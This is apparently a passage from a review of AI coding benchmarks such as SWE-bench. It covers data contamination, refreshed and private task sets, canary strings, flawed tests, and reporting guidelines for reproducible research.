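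Private tasks are more informative when researchers track scores on them over time. SWE-Bench Pro also holds back 858 tasks. If newer models improve more on the public tasks than on these, leakage is a likely cause, because the difficulty of both sets stays the same.

However, a private benchmark can leak when researchers use it. To test a commercial model, a researcher has to send the tasks to the company that runs it, and Baltes and colleagues warn that test data can end up in later training. A contract can forbid this, but outsiders can't easily check that the company complies.

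### Replacing old tasks with new ones

Regularly updated benchmarks address temporal contamination by adding tasks newer than the models. This used to take too much work to do often. According to *SWE-bench Goes Live!*, 68 experts needed about a year to build the 1,632 tasks of Multi-SWE-bench, which covers several programming languages.

*SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) automated the work. The team began with about 450,000 pull requests from more than 30,000 Python projects, and simple filters kept about 153,400. A language model then read each project's installation instructions and wrote as many as three setup recipes, which succeeded for at least one task in 31% of the projects. A program then ran the tests before and after each human fix, as in SWE-bench. This left 21,336 tasks, and the team chose 294 for a leaderboard. The team runs every model itself, five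 times and in the same scaffold, and flags any score that includes issues older than the model's release.

SWE-bench-Live uses a similar process, with an agent that sets up each project. Old code often breaks with new libraries, so the agent can install only library versions that existed when the bug was open. SWE-bench-Live also repeats the tests several times and drops tasks whose results change. The plan was to add tasks every month.

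Scores do fall on these benchmarks, but the reason is harder to establish. SWE-bench-Live reports that the same combinations of agent and model scored lower on its tasks than on SWE-bench, and suggests that models may be overfitted to the older benchmark. But its first release covers issues from January 2024 to April 2025, and the model in its best-scoring combination, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out in February 2025. Most of the "live" tasks were therefore older than the model, and the wider range of projects may explain much of the drop.

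Badertdinov and colleagues offer a better comparison, because they tested two versions of the same model, DeepSeek-V3, on three sets of tasks.

| Tasks | December 2024 version | March 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 35.2% | 39.7% |
| Issues from January 2025 | 19.1% | 21.7% |
| Issues from March and April 2025 | 21.9% | 21.3% |

Both versions score far lower on the newer issues, but that may simply be because those tasks are harder. The difference between the versions is more informative, because both attempted the same tasks. The March version is ahead on the two older sets and slightly behind on the newest one. Contamination would produce this pattern, but chance could too, because the published percentages imply only about 110 tasks in each of the newer sets, too few to detect a real gain of two or three points.

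Automation also lets more flawed tasks through. Badertdinov and colleagues replaced human reviewers with a model trained on the human reviews from SWE-bench Verified. The model correctly classified whether an issue was clear in 79% of 413 trial cases, but always choosing the more common answer would have been right in 80%. It correctly classified whether the tests were fair in 67% of cases, compared with 56% for always choosing the more common answer. The team acknowledges that some tasks may be unsolvable, which can lower scores. A fall in scores on new tasks may therefore reflect worse tasks as well as less contamination.

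The design has two other weaknesses. The fixed scaffold makes the comparison between models fairer, but it doesn't use their built-in tool calling, so it may understate how well some of them perform. The team also published its 21,336 tasks as training material. A model trained on thousands of them may do well on next month's tasks because it has learned their format, which is distributional contamination.

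Renewing a benchmark also makes progress harder to track, as Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*. If the best score rises from 30% in May to 35% in September, either the models improved or the September tasks were easier. Running the May models on the September tasks would show which, unless developers have withdrawn those models.

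### Disguising, marking and encoding tasks

Altered copies keep a known bug and its tests but change the text around them. Sallou and colleagues recommended this early on and tried it with ChatGPT-3.5 on two faulty Java methods from Defects4J. They deleted the documentation, renamed the method and its inputs, and asked the model to write tests. For one method, the changes made no clear difference to how much code the tests covered. For the other, the tests written for the original version covered 71% of the code's branches, but none of those written for the altered version compiled.

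The alteration also made the task harder, so lost memory may not fully explain the second result. The researchers had renamed `reciprocal` as `complementary`, which means something else, and had deleted the explanation that might have cleared up the confusion. The later experiment with disguised repositories was far larger and found drops of 6 to 14 points, but part of those drops may also be due to added difficulty. Altering a benchmark can also fail to remove the effect of memory. In Singh's controlled experiment, most of the benefit of having seen an answer remained after rewording.

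A canary string is a long random code that benchmark makers place in their files. Model developers can search their training data for it and discard any file that contains it. If a model can reproduce the code, it was almost certainly trained on at least one such file, because the code is too long and random to guess. Baltes and colleagues recommend canary strings for new benchmarks.

A canary string protects only the files that contain it. Someone who copies a task into a blog post may leave the string out, and a model developer may ignore it. Benchmarks built from public projects have a larger gap, because the fix is also in the project's own repository, which has no canary string. Wu and colleagues found most of SWE-bench Verified's fixes in a public collection of code, and a canary string in the benchmark's files would not have kept any of them out. A model's failure to recite the string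 is therefore weak evidence that it has not seen the answers.

Al-Lawati and colleagues propose something more ambitious, a benchmark that a model can answer but cannot learn from. When a model reads a question, each of its layers converts every token into lists of numbers called keys and values. The model can write its answer using only these lists and the state of the last token just before the final layer. Training, they argue, needs the words themselves. For a question of t tokens and a model with L layers, they would therefore publish

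(K and V for tokens 1 to t in layers 1 to L, the last token's state in layer L − 1, the answer)

with only the answer in ordinary text. Such a dataset needs three properties. Recovering the question must be impractical, the model must answer about as well as it would from the text, and a translation must exist for other models, because each model has its own internal numbers. They suggest encoding the questions with one widely used "anchor" model and translating from there.

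The first property looks hard to achieve in this form. In most current models, the values in the first layer depend only on the token, not on its neighbours. Anyone with a copy of the anchor model, which the suggested translation method requires anyway, could compute these values for every token in its vocabulary and look up the question one token at a time. Leaving out the first layer would not help, because the model needs it to write the answer.

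Encoding suits self-contained questions better than software tasks, because an agent has to read and edit a real repository in plain text, and the fix may already be public. Al-Lawati and colleagues present their paper as a call for research, and it does not yet offer anything that someone building a coding benchmark could use.

### Open to inspection or protected from leaks?

These remedies all face a conflict between allowing outside inspection and preventing leakage. Outsiders can inspect a public benchmark, but models can be trained on it. Keeping the benchmark private reduces leakage, but readers then have to trust whoever runs it.

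SWE-Bench Pro shows the drawbacks of both public and private tasks. Public access let outsiders find its faulty tasks, but it also let models copy the fixes. The same company built the private tasks, which may have similar faults, but outsiders can't check. If 30% of the private tasks were broken too, faulty tests would explain part of the low scores on private code.

Some arrangements reduce the conflict. A benchmark's makers can let independent reviewers see the private tasks under a confidentiality agreement, and publish the reviewers' error counts. They can also keep each batch of tasks private until a new batch is ready, then publish the old one so that outsiders can audit its scores. Late audits are still useful, because a team that knows others will eventually read its tasks has a reason to check them carefully. Both arrangements still require trust while the tasks are in use.

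### Stronger tests and better reviews

Protecting a benchmark from leaks does not fix bad tests. Adding tests catches more wrong patches, but tests that a model writes without a full specification can also reject correct code. A new test is safer if several different solutions that people have judged correct all pass it.

Human review helps less than its cost suggests. The developers who screened SWE-bench Verified missed many faults, but they could only imagine how someone might solve a task. Later reviewers had dozens of failed attempts to study and could see where a reasonable solution went wrong. Benchmark makers could get much of this benefit by running several models before release and having people read the failed attempts.

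Human and model reviewers also miss different problems. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, the engineers blamed weak tests more than twice as often as the automated pipeline did. But Aggarwal and Hu's two-model check caught about nine in ten over-strict tasks without a panel of engineers. The best approach so far seems to be to have models flag suspicious tasks and people judge them, although the people won't see faulty tasks that the models fail to flag.

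The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which Zhu and colleagues published in 2025, turns such lessons into questions for benchmark makers. Its three parts cover whether the tasks are sound, whether the grader is sound, and what the makers should report. Applying the checklist to CVE-Bench, a benchmark of attacks on websites with known flaws, reduced the overestimate of agents' performance by 33%. This is encouraging, but it comes from a single benchmark that some of the same researchers had built. People who know a benchmark less well might find fewer of its faults with the checklist.

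### Rules for researchers

A paper that uses a sound benchmark can still mislead if the researchers choose a weak baseline or leave out the model's version. Sallou and colleagues wrote the first widely used recommendations for this field. They asked researchers to repeat each query, record the model version and date, test altered code, take projects from several sources and compare commercial models with open ones. They also asked AI companies to provide clear version numbers, fixed random seeds and a service for checking whether a project was in the training data.

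Companies have met some of these requests. Dated model versions are now common, and OpenAI introduced a seed setting, though it does not guarantee identical answers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still do not publish their training data.

The paper also shows how easily such problems spread. Sallou and colleagues cite the 2023 fall in executable code from ChatGPT as evidence that models change over time, but most of that fall came from formatting marks. They also swap the figures for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5.

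Baltes and 21 colleagues built on this work with eight guidelines, which they last revised in May 2026. Each guideline separates requirements from recommendations. A researcher may skip a recommendation but should explain why.

| Guideline | Required | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Declare the use of a model | Which model, how and where in the study | Its purpose and expected benefits |
| Model version | Exact version, settings and date of the experiment | Default settings, checksums, reasons for the choice |
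| System and prompts | A description of the system, and all prompts | The source code |
| Records of runs | Full logs in studies of how people use models, if privacy allows | Logs in other studies |
| Baselines, benchmarks and measures | Reasons for each benchmark and measure, and statistical tests for comparisons | Repeated runs, methods without a language model, an analysis of failures |
| Open model | At least one in a benchmark study | One in most other studies |
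| Human checks | If people judge the output, a definition of what they judge | Such checks wherever automatic measures fall short |
| Limitations | Leakage, randomness, and how far the results generalise | Steps to reduce each problem |

A name such as "GPT-5" is not enough to identify the version of a model used in a study. Baltes and colleagues' example of good reporting gives a dated version of GPT-4, the temperature and other settings, the seed, the day of the experiment and OpenAI's "fingerprint" for the system. Researchers can use the fingerprint to detect that something has changed, but not to restore the old system. For an open model, a checksum identifies the exact file, and anyone who has kept the file can run it again.

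The main argument for including an open model is that at least part of a study stays repeatable after a company withdraws the commercial model. The commercial result still cannot be repeated, so if a technique helps the commercial model but not the open one, later researchers can confirm only that it did not help the open one.

Researchers have to explain why a benchmark's tasks and scoring suit their question, and may not defend a measure only by saying that earlier papers used it. Anyone who releases a new benchmark must also disclose where and when they collected the data.

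Experts developed the guidelines through discussion, then revised them in response to outside readers and journal reviewers. Baltes and colleagues chose their examples to illustrate good practice and did not test whether studies that follow the guidelines reach more reliable conclusions. The experiments described in earlier sections support many of the individual rules, but not yet the guidelines as a whole.

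### One study, reported twice

A hypothetical study illustrates what the rules change. In it, a team builds a repair tool that makes a model write a failing test before fixing a bug.

| | Weak report | Corrected report |
|---|---|---|
| Model | "A leading commercial model" | Dated version, settings and test dates, and the same tests on an open model |
| Benchmark | SWE-bench Verified, "the standard benchmark" | Verified, for comparison with earlier work, and 200 tasks newer than both models, with web access blocked |
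| Comparison | 74% against 61% for the best earlier tool | 74.0% against 71.2% for the same model in a plain scaffold |
| Uncertainty | One run | Five runs, with a lead of 2.8 points (95% range 0.6 to 5.0) |
| Newer tasks | None | 48.5% against 48.0%, a lead of 0.5 points (range −3.0 to 4.0) |
| Cost per task | Not given | $1.10 against $0.50. For $1.10, two attempts in the plain scaffold, with its own tests choosing, solve 73.4% |
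| Grading | The benchmark's tests | The same tests, and two researchers who read 50 passing patches and judged six wrong |
| Limitations | "Models are random and may have seen the data" | Both models could have seen the fixes in Verified, and all tasks are in Python |
| Materials | "Available on request" | Prompts, logs, patches and the result for every task |
| Conclusion | Writing tests first greatly improves repair | Writing tests first brings a small gain on Verified, and none that the team could detect on newer tasks |

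About ten points of the original 13-point lead disappear once both methods use the same model. Most of the rest disappears when the plain scaffold gets the same budget. The tool might still be worth using on tasks where a wrong patch would cause serious problems, but this study doesn't show that.

The weak report cost $550, for 500 attempts at $1.10 each. The corrected one costs $5,600 for five runs of 700 tasks with both methods, not counting the open model or the time to read patches. A small university group may not be able to afford that, and Baltes and colleagues acknowledge that more repetition also uses more energy. They ask researchers to justify the number of runs but do not set a minimum. Many of the other corrections cost almost nothing. Giving the version and date takes one sentence, and the team already has the result for every task on its computer.

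The example also shows a weakness in the rules. Comparing the tool with the same model in a plain scaffold changed the conclusion most, but for studies of new tools, the rules recommend suitable baselines without requiring them. The team could give the exact model version, publish its prompts, explain its choice of benchmark, test the difference between 74% and 61% for statistical significance, and discuss leakage carefully. This would meet the main requirements, but the paper could still report a 13-point improvement that came mostly from a newer model.

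### Ratings and audit trails

Other proposals would change what readers see next to a paper or a score. A conference badge is a yes-or-no verdict on a paper's artifact. Siddiq and colleagues, who reviewed 640 papers for obstacles to reproducing them, propose a Reproducibility Maturity Model that would rate papers by degree on several dimensions. Half of the 2025 papers with badges in their sample did not give exact software versions, which a separate rating for versions would show.

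More detailed ratings need more work from reviewers, who are usually volunteers. If reviewers base ratings only on looking through files, as Siddiq and colleagues did in their study, a high rating will not show that the code runs. Ratings would also need an expiry date or a regular recheck, since code can stop working when a library changes.

Ganhotra wants a similar record for benchmark scores, under the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The record would cover how people reviewed the tasks and what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the makers did to limit leakage, and how much uncertainty remains. If some tasks are cleaner than the rest, it would also include a separate score for those. Ganhotra would extend the rule to companies' internal benchmarks. A company could follow much of it without revealing any tasks, by publishing the number of tasks, the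 checks it made and the margin of error.

Wu and colleagues calculated a second score using only the tasks they classed as clean. On SWE-bench Verified, the leading agent scored about four points lower on these tasks. There are only 174 of them, so the second score has a margin of error of about 6.5 points and mainly shows that the agent's success did not depend on contaminated tasks. They report that removing the contaminated tasks from Multi-SWE-bench lowered the ten best scores by up to 55.9%, and they attribute this larger effect to harder tasks and older models. Someone choosing an agent from that leaderboard would badly need the second score, although clean tasks may also be harder for other reasons.

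Publishing an audit trail can itself cause leaks. A public list of the function names that hidden tests require would make the grading easier to understand, but it would also expose those names to the next generation of models. Benchmark makers could avoid this by repairing the tasks before publishing the list, or by waiting to publish it until they retire the benchmark.

### Do people follow the rules, and does it help?

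Most published papers are older than the revised guidelines, so it is too early to judge the guidelines' effect. Practice was already improving in some ways and getting worse in others. More papers discussed contamination in 2025 than in 2023, but more also left out exact software versions or used only commercial models.

The more serious objection is that researchers can satisfy a checklist in form only. The audit by Angulo and colleagues gives some idea of how common this is. Two people outside the project read model announcements, benchmark papers and third-party evaluations from across AI, and recorded whether each document mentioned each item and whether it gave the full details. The table covers the 38 documents in the final count, but the row on finding answers during the test covers only the 21 whose models had a way to look for them.

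| Item | Mentioned at all | Reported in full |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold, budget and number of attempts | 92% | 13% |
| Results for separate groups of tasks | 58% | 39% |
| A way to generate fresh tasks | 50% | 11% |
| Safeguards against finding answers during the test | 38% | 5% |
| Safeguards against direct contamination | 21% | 5% |

Nearly every document mentioned the scaffold or budget, but only about one in eight gave enough detail to show what the researchers had done. These rates are rough because the two readers often disagreed. In the main part of the audit, they gave the first item the same rating in only 48% of documents, mainly because they differed on what counts as identifying a scaffold. If trained readers can't agree on whether a paper meets a rule, busy reviewers will probably not enforce it consistently.

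Angulo and colleagues propose a short form to attach to each score. It accepts "unknown" as an answer, which makes honest reporting easier because researchers often can't know what a commercial model has seen. The form still relies on self-reporting, and its checking program can detect incomplete entries but not false ones. The program also flags one of the project's own worked examples, which marks answers found during the test as "controlled" although nobody had monitored whether the agent stayed inside the test machine.

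Reviewers can discourage compliance in form only. Baltes and colleagues advise them to treat a missing detail as a small correction, but a limitations section made of stock phrases as a possible reason for major revision. The sentence in the weak report above, that models are random and may have seen the data, would fit almost any paper in the field. A useful version lists the tasks at risk and gives the result without them.

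Rules that require data are harder to satisfy superficially than rules that require discussion. A team can write a vague paragraph about weak tests, but if it publishes its patches, anyone can run better tests on them. Researchers learned much of what they now know about SWE-bench Verified this way. Teams had submitted their agents' patches to a public leaderboard, and others later regraded thousands of them with tests created after the patches were written.
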